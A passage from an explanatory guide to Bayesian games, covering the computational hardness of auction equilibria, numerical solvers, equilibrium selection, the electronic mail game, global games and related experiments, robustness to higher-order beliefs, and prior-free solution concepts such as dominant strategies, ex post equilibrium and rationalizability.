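| **Differing** | Discrete | Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | NP-complete | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024 |
| **Differing** | Discrete | Find a mixed equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024 |
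| **Common, correlated** | Discrete | Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | NP-hard | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2025 |
| **Common, correlated** | Discrete | Find an approximate mixed equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
| **Common, independent** | Continuous | Find an approximate pure equilibrium, with special rules for ties | PPAD-complete | Chen and Peng |
| **Common, independent** | Continuous | Find an approximate pure equilibrium, with a fair draw for ties | Fast for any fixed ε | Chen and Peng |
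| **Common, independent and identical** | Discrete | Find an approximate mixed equilibrium in which all bidders use the same rule | Fast for any fixed ε | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024 |

Chen and colleagues describe the general problem with independent values as "wide open", but the results for correlated values already show that a common prior does not guarantee an equilibrium that is easy to compute.

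### What these results leave possible

A hardness result concerns the worst case, so even if the usual beliefs about these classes are right and no fast algorithm solves every auction of a given kind, many auctions of that kind may still be easy. The hard auctions in the 2021 paper have few possible bids and simple distributions, but many bidders. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give a fast algorithm for auctions where the numbers of bidders and possible bids are fixed and the distributions are piecewise polynomial, and it works even if the priors differ.

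An analyst can also make an auction easier to analyse by considering fewer bids, an idea that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues credit to Chen and Peng. Suppose bids can be any whole number of pence up to £1, and the analyst keeps only the multiples of 5p. In an equilibrium of this smaller auction, a bidder could gain at most 4p by switching to one of the excluded bids, because rounding that bid up to the next multiple of 5p would win at least as often and cost at most 4p more. The equilibrium is therefore a 4p-approximate equilibrium of the original auction. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use this method for correlated values when there are few bidders, or when the bidders are all alike. They require a form of positive correlation called affiliation, in which a higher value for one bidder makes higher values for the others more likely.

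A weaker solution concept can also be easier to compute. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator privately recommends an action to each type, and no type gains by ignoring the recommendation. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can find an exact correlated equilibrium of the first-price auction, even if the priors differ. But a correlated equilibrium makes sense as a prediction only if something in the real situation could do the mediator's job, such as a signal that all the bidders observe.

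Hardness also affects whether real players will reach an equilibrium, even if they use trial and error instead of calculating one. If a simple process of trial and error always reached an equilibrium quickly, a computer could imitate it, and the problem would not be hard. In a large auction of one of the hard kinds, the analyst therefore needs some other reason to expect equilibrium play.

### Practical solvers and where they fail

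The simplest method is to guess what the players will do, calculate everyone's best responses, then calculate the best responses to those, and so on. It works well in the duopoly. If each firm starts by expecting its rival to make nothing, it makes 12 units on average. The next averages are 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25, which approach the equilibrium average of 8. In the auction with values of 0 or 1, the method cycles forever, with bids rising from 0.1 to 0.5 and then returning to 0.1.

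Auctions with unequal bidders need a different method. The bidders' shared highest bid, B, was 2/3 in the earlier auction with values on [0,1] and [0,2], but with other distributions the analyst usually has to find it numerically. *Auctions* credits the standard method, *backward shooting*, to Marshall and colleagues (1994). The analyst guesses B, follows the two differential equations down towards a bid of zero, and adjusts the guess if the solution goes wrong on the way.

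The auction with a known answer makes it possible to see how sensitive the method is. For a guess of B, the two inverse bidding rules satisfy

(φ₁ − x)(φ₂ − x) = x² + 2 − 3B

Each bracket on the left is the profit a bidder makes from winning with a bid of x. If B is exactly 2/3, the right side is x², and both bidding rules fall smoothly to zero. If B is too low, some bidders with positive values bid zero. If B is too high, the right side reaches zero while x is still positive, so one bidder is bidding their full value and the equations break down.

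A guess of 0.667 instead of 2/3 causes a breakdown at a bid of about 0.03. To reach a bid of 0.001, the guess has to be within about 0.0000003 of the right answer. *Auctions* reports a proof by Fibich and Gavious (2011) that no backward-shooting algorithm can converge in a small region around zero. The guess of 0.667 still gives nearly correct answers for high bids, which may be enough for someone who only needs to know how high-value bidders behave.

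Other problems arise when neither bidder is stronger throughout, for example because one is more likely to have a very high or very low value. *Auctions* describes a newer method for these cases by Au (2014). The method uses a grid of bids, finds the values at which each bidder is indifferent between two neighbouring bids, and then makes the grid finer. It gives the right answer in cases with a known solution, and passes a visual test of accuracy that backward shooting sometimes fails. When *Auctions* appeared in 2015, nobody had an algorithm that provably converged to the equilibrium of an auction with unequal bidders. Chen and Peng's scheme is now guaranteed to find an approximate equilibrium, but only when the list of possible bids is finite.

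The analyst should check the output of any method by calculating the most that any type could gain by changing its action. This gain can be small even when the strategies are far from an exact equilibrium. In the earlier auction, for example, a solver that tolerates losses of 3 percent could return a bid of either 0.43 or 0.50 for the stronger bidder with value 1. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues treat getting close to an exact equilibrium as a separate problem, and show that it is among the hardest problems in another class, FIXP.

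### When there are two equilibria

Suppose two firms are deciding whether to invest in a joint project. If both invest, each receives 10. If only one invests, it receives nothing. Investing costs a firm either 4 or 12, with equal probability and independently of the other firm's cost, and each firm knows only its own cost. All of this is common knowledge.

A high-cost firm never invests, because its cost of 12 is more than the project could pay. A low-cost firm's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. If low-cost firms invest, each of them expects 1/2 × 10 − 4 = 1, which is more than the 0 it would get by not investing, so this is an equilibrium. Neither firm investing is also an equilibrium, because a low-cost firm that invested alone would lose 4. In a third, mixed equilibrium, low-cost firms invest with probability 0.8.

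The table gives the expected profits of a low-cost firm 1 and a low-cost firm 2, in that order.

| | Firm 2 invests if its cost is low | Firm 2 never invests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 invests if its cost is low** | 1, 1 | −4, 0 |
| **Firm 1 never invests** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each firm asks its own analyst to solve the game. Firm 1's analyst finds the equilibrium with investment, and firm 2's analyst finds the one without. Both analysts have the right prior, know what the other firm believes, and have solved the game correctly, but a low-cost firm 1 still loses 4 when it expected to gain 1. It should invest only if it is at least 80 percent sure that firm 2 is playing the equilibrium with investment.

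The initial guess given to the software can determine which equilibrium it finds, without anyone noticing. Suppose an analyst uses repeated best responses. If the initial guess is that low-cost firms invest, the method stays at the equilibrium with investment. If the guess is that they invest with probability 0.7, which is below the critical 0.8, the method moves to the equilibrium without investment.

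### Theories of selection

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to remove this ambiguity in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. They wanted a procedure that would pick exactly one equilibrium in every game, so that rational players who all used it would select the same equilibrium.

One of their criteria is *payoff dominance*, which favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone. In the joint project, it selects investment, since low-cost firms gain and high-cost firms stay out either way. Another is *risk dominance*, which favours the equilibrium that players lose more by leaving. A low-cost firm loses 1 by leaving the equilibrium with investment and 4 by leaving the one without. In a game with two players and two actions, risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses. Here the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and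 4 × 4 = 16, so it selects no investment.

Under the 1988 theory, payoff dominance takes priority, so the firms should invest. Harsanyi's new theory of 1995 relies on risk dominance instead, and under it they would not invest. Two firms that both follow Harsanyi could therefore fail to coordinate if they use different theories.

Private priors can also lead the firms to choose different equilibria, even if they agree on the criterion. Suppose both use risk dominance, but firm 1 thinks its rival has a low cost with probability 90 percent, while firm 2 thinks 50 percent. Each assumes that the other shares its estimate. For firm 1, leaving the equilibrium with investment means giving up 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so it compares 5 × 5 = 25 with 16 and invests. Firm 2 compares 1 with 16 and does not invest. If both estimates were common knowledge, both firms would compare 5 × 1 = 5 with 16, and neither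 would invest. The firms therefore need to know each other's beliefs even when they share a rule, because otherwise they may apply it to different games.

Analysts often use symmetry as a simpler criterion. If the players are in identical positions and have no indication of who should do what, it is reasonable to look for an equilibrium in which they all follow the same rule. In Chicken, this excludes the two equilibria in which one player yields and the other holds out. In the remaining mixed equilibrium, each player holds out with probability 1/3, so both hold out one time in nine. Symmetry does not narrow the choice in the joint project, because all its equilibria are symmetric. Analysts can also assume that each player has slightly noisy private information. This can leave only one equilibrium, but which one then depends on small doubts about what others believe.

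Any theory that compares equilibria also needs a list of them, which may be impossible to obtain in a large game. Conitzer and Sandholm show that counting the Nash equilibria of a game is at least as hard as any problem in NP. They also show that, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding an equilibrium that scores close to the best on certain natural measures. These results apply to Bayesian games too, because an ordinary game is a Bayesian game in which each player has only one type.

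### What to report

An analyst with no convincing reason to choose one equilibrium should report all those found and what they have in common. In the joint project, high-cost firms stay out in every equilibrium. The probability that both firms invest is 25 percent in the equilibrium with investment, 16 percent in the mixed one and zero in the one without investment, so anyone relying on the project should plan for at least a 75 percent chance that it will not happen.

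The critical probability of 80 percent is probably the most useful number for a low-cost firm. The firm may know its rival well enough to judge whether its own confidence reaches that level, even if it cannot determine from any theory which equilibrium to expect. It may also be able to raise its confidence by talking to the rival before either invests.

In a larger game, the analyst can run the solver from many starting points and report the number of starting points and the equilibria found. If every run ends at the same equilibrium, that is some evidence, but not proof, that there are no others. A uniqueness theorem is better if one exists and the game meets its conditions.

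## Checking whether the prediction survives small doubts about beliefs

Every type space leaves out beliefs that are almost the same as the ones it includes. The analyst can check whether this matters by adding types with slightly different beliefs, or a small chance that the payoffs are different, and solving the game again. In the duopoly, the firms' outputs barely change, because each further layer of belief has half the effect of the one before. But when players want to match each other's actions, a doubt many layers up in their beliefs about each other's beliefs can reverse the prediction.

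### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known example in 1989. Two players each choose between a safe action, A, and a risky action, B. The state of the world is either a or b, and the payoffs are:

| | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| **Both play A** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **Both play B** | 0 each | 1 each |
| **One plays A and the other plays B** | 0 for A, −2 for B | 0 for A, −2 for B |

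Rubinstein requires only that the loss from playing B alone exceed the gain from successful coordination, so the values 1 and 2 are only examples. States a and b have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

If it were common knowledge that the state was b, both players could play B in equilibrium and earn 1 each. But only player 1 learns the state. If it is b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms it. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent, and then chooses an action.

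The solution starts with the player who has the best reason to play A, and works along the chain of messages:

1. Player 1 sees state a. A never pays less than B in this state, so suppose player 1 plays A.
2. Player 2 has received nothing. Either the state is a, or it is b and the first message got lost. The probability of a is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49 × 0.1), or about 0.91. Player 1 plays A in state a, so player 2 plays A too.
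3. Player 1 sees state b but gets no reply. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The message is therefore the one that got lost with probability 0.1/0.19 = 1/(2 − 0.1), or about 0.53. In that case player 2 has received nothing and plays A. Playing B earns player 1 at most 0.474 × 1 − 0.526 × 2 ≈ −0.58, whereas playing A earns 0.
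4. Player 2 has received one message, and has had no answer to the confirmation. Player 2 gives probability 0.53 to the confirmation having got lost, which would put player 1 in the position of step 3. So player 2 plays A.

Every later step repeats the same calculation. The players therefore never play B, however many messages arrive.

A more reliable network would not help. If it lost only one message in a million, the computers would exchange about a million messages on average when the state was b, but a player waiting for a reply would still think it slightly more likely than not that their own last message was lost.

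Each message that arrives adds one layer of knowledge. Player 2 learns from the first message that the state is b, player 1 learns from the second that player 2 knows this, and so on. Even after twenty messages, the players act as they would if none had arrived.

### Which approximations to common knowledge are safe

If player 1's computer sends one message and player 2's computer does not confirm it, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 plays B in state b and player 2 plays B if the message arrives. Player 1 then expects to earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 in state b. The players coordinate on B nine times out of ten in that state, although player 1 is never certain that player 2 knows the state. With confirmations, these strategies are no longer an equilibrium, because a player 1 who gets no reply becomes much less confident that the message arrived.

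Counting layers of knowledge is therefore a poor way to judge how close a situation is to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed a better measure in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. Their definition copies that of common knowledge, but replaces knowing something with giving it a probability of p or more. A fact is *common p-belief* if every player is at least that confident of it, at least that confident that all the players are, and so on without end.

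Common p-belief involves infinitely many conditions, but the analyst can establish them all at once by finding an event F such that, whenever F happens, every player gives probability at least p to both F and the fact in question. If such an event has happened, the fact is common p-belief. In the game with one message, F is "the state is b and the message arrived". When F happens, player 1 gives it probability 0.9 and player 2 is certain of it, so it is common 0.9-belief that the state is b.

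In the full electronic mail game, the highest possible p is only 0.474. F must exclude a player 2 who has received no messages, because that player thinks the state is probably a. A player 1 whose message got no reply assigns probability only 0.474 to player 2 having received it. If p is higher than that, F must also exclude this player 1, then a player 2 who has received one message, and so on until nobody remains.

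A player who knows that the state is b should play B if the other player will do so with probability at least 2/3, since the expected payoff from B, p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2, is zero at p = 2/3. With a single message the probability is 0.9, which is high enough, but with endless confirmations it is only 0.474. The result also depends on the payoffs. If the loss from playing B alone were 0.5 instead of 2, the critical probability would be 1/3, and the players could coordinate on B in the game with endless confirmations as soon as player 2 had received a message.

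Monderer and Samet proved more generally that if the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief, with p close to 1, then each equilibrium of the game with common knowledge has an approximate equilibrium close to it. The definition of common p-belief uses only interim beliefs, and the type spaces in Oyama's *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (2015) do not need a common prior, so an analyst can also use the definition when priors differ. However, the result guarantees only that the equilibrium remains possible. In the game with one message, it is still an equilibrium for both players to always play A.

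### How a little noise leaves one equilibrium

Ordinary measurement error can have an effect similar to that of the unusual message system in the electronic mail game. In an example from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993), two firms decide whether to invest. A firm that invests earns θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 otherwise. A firm that does not invest earns 0.

When θ is common knowledge, each firm invests if θ is above 1, whatever the other does, and neither invests if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does.

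*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) analyses a version where each firm observes θ with a small private error. Firm i sees the signal xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Before seeing its signal, each firm considers every value of θ equally likely. Games with noisy private signals of this kind are called *global games*. A firm with signal x expects θ to be x on average. It thinks its rival's signal is normally distributed around x with standard deviation √2·σ, because both signals contain an error.

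Suppose the rival invests only if its signal is above some cutoff k. The firm's expected payoff from investing is then

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The second term is the probability that the rival's signal is below k, in which case the firm invests alone and gets 1 less.

If both firms use the same cutoff k, a firm whose signal is exactly k must be indifferent. It thinks its rival is equally likely to have a higher or a lower signal, so its expected payoff is k − 1/2. The cutoff is therefore 1/2, whatever the size of σ.

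No other strategy survives repeated elimination. A firm with a signal below 0 will not invest, even if it is sure that its rival will. Knowing this, a firm with a signal just above 0 will not invest either, because its rival may well have a signal below 0. The same argument works downwards from 1. With σ = 0.1, the first few rounds are:

| Round | Firms never invest below | Firms always invest above |
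|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| **3** | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **4** | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| **5** | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| **Limit** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If θ is 0.3 and the noise is tiny, both firms know that they would gain by investing together, but they almost certainly do not invest. Risk dominance leads to the same prediction. A firm loses θ by leaving the equilibrium with investment and 1 − θ by leaving the equilibrium without it, so investment is risk-dominant only when θ is above 1/2.

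Smaller noise makes the firms better informed, but the prediction then relies on them reasoning much further about each other. The lower limit reaches 0.40 in the sixth round when σ = 0.1, but takes more than 40 rounds when σ = 0.01. The prediction is the same in both cases.

Morris and Shin extend the result to many players, where investing pays θ − 1 plus the proportion of others who invest. The cutoff is again 1/2. A player at the cutoff thinks every proportion of others investing, from none to all, is equally likely. In games like this one, with two actions and identical players who gain more from an action when others choose it, analysts can therefore find the limiting equilibrium by calculating the best response to that uniform belief.

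### Public information changes the answer

The cutoff of 1/2 depends on the firms having no useful public information about θ. Suppose they also see a public forecast whose error has a standard deviation of about 0.063, compared with 0.01 for their private signals. Each firm's own signal is about six times as accurate as the forecast, so the forecast hardly affects its estimate of θ, but it changes the cutoff a lot. Firms invest only when their signal is above about 0.72 if the forecast is 0.4, and above about 0.28 if it is 0.6. A firm with a signal of 0.5 therefore stays out in the first case and invests in the second.

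A firm at the cutoff has to guess whether its rival's signal is higher or lower than its own. A low public forecast suggests that the rival's signal is lower, and even a small change in this guess matters when the rival reasons the same way. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets can react strongly to a central banker who says only what everyone already knew. If the public forecast is accurate enough compared with the private signals, the game has several equilibria again.

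Private noise alone selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in this game, but a suitable public forecast can select either one. An analyst who adds noise to choose between equilibria therefore also has to decide how much the players learn from public sources.

### An experiment with public and private information

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compares groups who knew the state exactly with groups who received noisy private signals of it. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions at universities in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students.

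In every situation, the computer drew a number Y between 10 and 90. The safe action paid 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky action paid Y if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise. A higher Y lowered the number of students needed. In most sessions, nine of the 15 students had to choose the risky action when Y was 44, but only six when Y was 56.

In 13 sessions the students saw Y itself. In the other 12, each student saw a private number within 10 of Y. Students made ten decisions in each round and played eight rounds with each safe payoff. After every round they learned the true values of Y and how many students had chosen the risky action.

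Almost all the students switched to the risky action once the number they saw was high enough. The table shows the value of Y at which the risky action began to succeed, for first-time participants in the version of the game used in most sessions. The second row instead gives the predicted cutoff for the private signal.

| | Safe action pays 20 | Safe action pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff dominance** | 20 | 50 |
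| **Global game with the experiment's private noise** | 42 | 66 |
| **Global game as noise vanishes** | 44 | 64 |
| **Take the risk only if nobody else is needed** | 76 | 76 |
| **Observed with public information** | 40 | 53 |
| **Observed with private information** | 44 | 55 |

The global game predicted the students' choices well when the safe action paid 20. When the safe action paid 50, the students took the risk far more often than the theory predicted, and their choices came closer to payoff dominance. But the theory correctly predicted that thresholds would rise when the safe action paid more and fall when the risky action needed fewer people.

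Public information made less difference than the theory might suggest. Groups with public information had thresholds about as predictable as those of groups with private information, even though the existence of several equilibria allowed them to settle on very different ones. On average, public information lowered the threshold by 2.45, so the risky action succeeded slightly more often. It also helped the students coordinate. The share of choices they would have wanted to change afterwards kept falling with public information, but levelled off at about one in ten with private information.

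Thresholds also depended on previous experience. When the safe action paid 20, they were about 5 lower in groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these groups had learned to trust each other to coordinate. The global game cannot explain this, because its prediction depends only on the payoffs and the players' information.

The experiment supports using a global game to predict how behaviour will change when payoffs change. It gives less reason to trust the exact cutoff it predicts, and it does not suggest that behaviour must be erratic when a model has several equilibria.

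### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

Doubts at high orders eliminated the risky action in the electronic mail game, but different doubts can eliminate the safe action. Weinstein and Yildiz show this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, using the investment game with θ = 0.4. Both equilibria exist if it is common knowledge that θ = 0.4, and a firm should invest if its rival will invest with probability at least 0.6.

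Suppose first that θ is equally likely to be −0.4 or 0.4. Firm 1 sees θ, and if it is 0.4, the firms' computers automatically exchange messages, each of which is lost with probability 1/2. Firm 1 does not invest when θ is −0.4. If firm 2 receives no message, it assigns probability 2/3 to θ being −0.4, so it does not invest either. If θ is 0.4 but firm 1 receives no reply, it assigns probability 2/3 to firm 2 having received nothing. It then expects at most 0.4 − 2/3 from investing, which is negative, so it does not invest. The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive, so neither firm ever invests.

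If 1.2 replaces −0.4 and messages are sent under the same conditions, both firms always invest. Firm 1 always invests when θ is 1.2. A firm 2 that receives no message thinks θ is probably 1.2, so it invests too. A firm 1 that receives no reply gives probability at least 2/3 to its rival investing, so it expects a payoff of at least 0.4 − 1/3 from investing, which is positive, and it invests.

After twenty messages, the firms in both versions know that θ is 0.4, know that they both know it, and so on for many layers. An analyst who saw only those layers could not tell the versions apart, even though each version has only one reasonable action and the two actions are opposites.

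The theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz extends this to all games with finitely many players and actions. It concerns rationalizable actions, the ones that survive repeated elimination. It also assumes *richness*, meaning that for every action, some possible payoffs make it the best choice whatever the others do. For any type in a finite model, any rationalizable action for that type, and any number of layers k, there is another type whose first k layers of belief are almost identical and for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The action remains the only rationalizable one after further small changes to the new type's beliefs.

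The proof builds the new type from the bottom of the hierarchy. If an action is rationalizable, it is a best response to some belief about the payoffs and the rival's actions. The proof replaces each of the rival's actions in that belief with a type of rival who is certain that the payoffs make that action the best choice, whatever anyone else does. The new type has the same belief about the payoffs but can expect only one pattern of behaviour from the rival. This leaves one best response, apart from ties, which a small change in beliefs can break. Repeating the construction moves the artificial certainty to higher and higher layers of the hierarchy.

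### What this does to equilibrium selection

Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that rules for choosing between equilibria, such as payoff dominance or risk dominance, add no prediction that survives every small change in beliefs. For any action that is rationalizable in the original model, there is a nearby model in which it is the only rationalizable action, and any selection rule must then select it. The only predictions that survive are therefore those that hold for all the rationalizable actions in the original model.

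The prediction for the duopoly survives small doubts about beliefs, because repeated elimination leaves only outputs of 11 and 5. In the joint project, where two firms profit only if both invest, the analyst can rely on high-cost firms staying out. But whether low-cost firms invest depends on higher-order beliefs that nobody can observe.

Requiring a common prior does not make the selection rules robust to small doubts about beliefs, because the nearby models can all have common priors. This is possible because finitely many layers of belief give so little evidence of whether priors are common. Lipman (2010), in *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models*, also found this for many infinite models. Repeating the game does not make the rules robust either. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, prove that in a repeated game, any feasible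 payoffs that give each player at least what they could guarantee themselves are the only rationalizable ones for some nearby types.

### Are such doubts plausible?

The richness assumption is the easiest part of the theorem to challenge because it requires the analyst to doubt every assumption about payoffs. In an auction, for example, someone must, at some layer, seriously consider that a bidder might want to bid exactly 0.37 regardless of the object's value or the other bids. Penta (2013) argues that this test is unnecessarily demanding in many settings, and studies what happens when some facts about payoffs remain common knowledge.

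The doubts may also be too unlikely to worry about. In the version where everybody invests, θ had a 1/2 chance of being 1.2, which is a large doubt for someone who thinks it is 0.4. Suppose instead that the firms share a prior that gives 1.2 a probability of 1 percent. For investment to spread along the chain of messages, each firm must assign probability at least 0.6 to its rival being at the previous link, where firms already invest. After the first link, each link can therefore be at most two thirds as likely as the one before, so the whole chain covers at most 7 percent of cases.

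Not investing spreads more easily, because a firm stays out if it thinks the chance that its rival will stay out is more than 0.4. Later links can then be more likely than earlier ones, and a 1 percent doubt can spread through the entire model. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proved in 1997 that in games with two players, two actions and two such equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives any sufficiently unlikely doubt if the players share a prior.

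This protection disappears when priors differ. Oyama and Tercieux (2005), in *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors*, show that an equilibrium then generally survives all unlikely doubts only if it is the only rationalizable outcome. A common prior makes the limits on successive links multiply along the chain of doubts. When priors differ, each player's beliefs limit only the links that player cannot tell apart, so the limits need not multiply and the chain can cover nearly everything.

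| What the analyst knows | What survives small doubts |
|---|---|
| **Doubts are unlikely and the prior is common** | The risk-dominant equilibrium, in two-player, two-action coordination games |
| **Doubts are unlikely but priors may differ** | In general, only a unique rationalizable outcome |
| **Only a finite number of layers of belief** | Only what is true of every rationalizable action |

Even without a common prior, an analyst may be able to dismiss the doubts as less likely than common knowledge. Suppose the analyst gives probability 80 percent to θ = 0.4 being common knowledge and 10 percent to each version with messages. If the firms have at least ten layers of knowledge, the probability of common knowledge rises above 99.9 percent, because a chain of messages rarely gets that far when each message has a 50 percent chance of being lost. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this reasoning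 where the situation really has an earlier stage with known probabilities. Their theorem is meant for situations without such a stage, where the players simply have beliefs and the modeller invents the prior.

### Players who reason only a few steps

Real people may not reason through enough steps for these doubts to matter. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, studies an electronic mail game in which each player can reason only a limited number of steps and thinks the other player reasons fewer. The payoffs in state b are the same as before, but playing B in state a always loses 2. Level 0 players do not reason and always play B.

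At level 1, player 1 plays A only in state a, and player 2 plays A only after receiving no message. Now consider a level-2 player 1 who has seen state b and received no reply. Playing B fails only if the message got lost and player 2 is at level 1, since a level-0 player 2 would play B anyway. If player 1 thinks player 2 is at level 1 with probability q, the expected payoff from B is

1 − 3 × 0.526q

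which is positive if q is below about 0.63. If player 1 is less sure than this that player 2 is at level 1, the chain of reasoning that eliminated B stops here.

Strzalecki proves that some fixed number of messages is enough for everyone to play B, however many steps they can reason, as long as sophisticated players do not become too sure that their opponents are almost as sophisticated as they are. This still holds if fewer than a third of players can reason without limit. If everyone believes the other player is exactly one level below them, more sophisticated players need more messages before they play B, and no number is enough for all of them. The result also depends on what level-0 players do, because if they always play A, everyone else can too.

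In an experiment by Colin Camerer that Strzalecki describes, people played a shortened version of the game several times with changing partners. At first, very few played safe, and nobody did after six or more messages. With repetition, players waited for more and more messages before taking the risk, until they required more than the experiment allowed and coordination collapsed. High-order doubts may therefore matter little when people are new to a game and much more once they have experience.

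### A checklist for the analyst

- **Remove actions that are never a best response**, and repeat until nothing more goes. If one action is left for each type, small doubts about beliefs will not change the prediction.
- **Calculate the critical probability.** Work out how confident a player must be in the others before taking a risky action, and check whether the players' information makes the relevant facts common p-belief at that level.
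- **Add doubts in both directions.** Include an unlikely type who always takes the risk, then one who never does, and solve the game each time. Try this with a common prior and with differing priors.
- **Separate public from private information.** List what all the players saw together, and vary how accurate it was.
- **Write down which payoff facts are beyond doubt**, so that the test does not include absurd types.
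- **Ask how experienced the players are.** If the game is new to them, try a model with only a few steps of reasoning as well.

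## Predicting play without relying on a prior

An analyst who cannot defend a prior can still predict some of what the players will do. Several methods assume less about beliefs than Bayes-Nash equilibrium does, but they usually give a range of possible actions instead of a single one. In a few games, the players' beliefs do not affect what they do.

### Bidding one's value

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the object is worth to them should bid exactly that, whatever they believe about their rivals.

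To prove this, let v be the bidder's value and m the highest rival bid. If m is below v, bidding v wins the object and earns v − m. Any other bid above m earns the same, because a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, and any bid below m earns nothing. If m is above v, bidding v earns nothing, as does any other bid below m, while a bid above m wins the object at a loss of m − v. If m equals v, every bid earns zero.

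Bidding v is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponents do. The proof uses no probabilities, so it holds whether the bidders' priors are common, different or private.

The analyst still needs a distribution of values to forecast the price. If two values are uniform on [0,1], the average price is 1/3, but only the analyst has to believe this distribution is right. The analyst also has to assume that bidders use their dominant strategies, because the auction has other equilibria. If one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, the high bidder wins and pays nothing, and the low bidder could win only by paying 1, so neither can gain by changing their bid.

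Most games have no dominant strategies. In the duopoly, a low-cost firm should make 15 units if its rival makes none and 10 if its rival makes 10. In some games, only certain types have a dominant strategy. In the joint project, where two firms profit only if both invest, staying out is dominant for a high-cost firm but not for a low-cost one.

### Strategies that work against every type

Suppose two companies are bidding for an oil field in a second-price auction. Each has its own estimate t, between 0 and 1, and the field is worth t plus half the rival's estimate to that company. Neither company knows what the field is worth to it, so neither can simply bid that amount.

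If both bid 1.5 times their own estimate, neither will regret its bid. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.4, the more optimistic company wins and pays 0.6 for a field worth 1.0 to it. To win, the other company would have had to pay 1.2 for a field worth 0.8 to it. In general, the winner earns the difference between the two estimates, and the other company would have lost the same amount if it had won.

In an *ex post equilibrium*, the players' actions at every combination of types form a Nash equilibrium of the game they would be playing if everyone knew all the types. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban (2018), in *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games*, prove that strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for every prior exactly when they form an ex post equilibrium.

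Let sᵢ be player i's strategy and t a combination of types. The ex post condition is that, for every t and every alternative action aᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t)

If this holds, multiplying both sides by the probability that type tᵢ assigns to the other types t₋ᵢ, and summing over all t₋ᵢ, gives the condition for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, whatever the probabilities are.

For the converse, suppose the strategies are an equilibrium for every prior. Under a prior that puts all its weight on one combination t, type tᵢ is certain of the other types, so each expected payoff in the equilibrium condition has only one term, and the condition reduces to the inequality above. The same argument works for every t.

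The first half of the proof uses only each type's own belief, so an ex post equilibrium remains an equilibrium when priors differ or are private. But the players still have to expect one another to follow these strategies. If the rival oil company bid only half its estimate, the field would always be worth more than the price. A company with an estimate of 0.2 should then bid at least 0.5, instead of 0.3, to make sure of winning.

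Few games have an ex post equilibrium, because each type needs a single action that is best against every type of opponent. In the duopoly, if both costs were known, a low-cost firm would make 10 units against a low-cost rival and 14 against a high-cost one. It cannot do both without knowing its rival's cost, so no ex post equilibrium exists. The requirement gets harder to meet as the number of types grows. If each of two firms has ten possible cost levels, they choose 20 outputs in total, one for each firm at each cost level, and the relevant pair must be an equilibrium for each of the 100 combinations of costs.

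### Eliminating actions

An analyst can assume only that the players are rational, are certain that the others are rational, and so on, without assuming that they expect a particular equilibrium. The players can then choose only rationalizable actions, which are those that survive repeated elimination of actions that are never best responses.

In the duopoly, this predicts a range of outputs without specifying beliefs about costs. A low-cost firm makes at most 15 units and a high-cost firm at most 9, their best outputs when the rival makes nothing. A firm can therefore expect at most 15 units from its rival, which sets a minimum for its own output, and so on.

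| Round | Low-cost firm makes | High-cost firm makes |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 to 15 | 0 to 9 |
| **2** | 7.5 to 15 | 1.5 to 9 |
| **3** | 7.5 to 14.25 | 1.5 to 8.25 |
| **4** | 7.88 to 14.25 | 1.88 to 8.25 |
| **Limit** | 8 to 14 | 2 to 8 |

The equilibrium outputs for even odds, 11 and 5, are in the middle of these ranges. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved in 2003 that the actions that survive this kind of procedure are the ones that could occur in equilibrium on some type space. So a low-cost firm makes at least 8 units in any equilibrium, whatever the firms believe.

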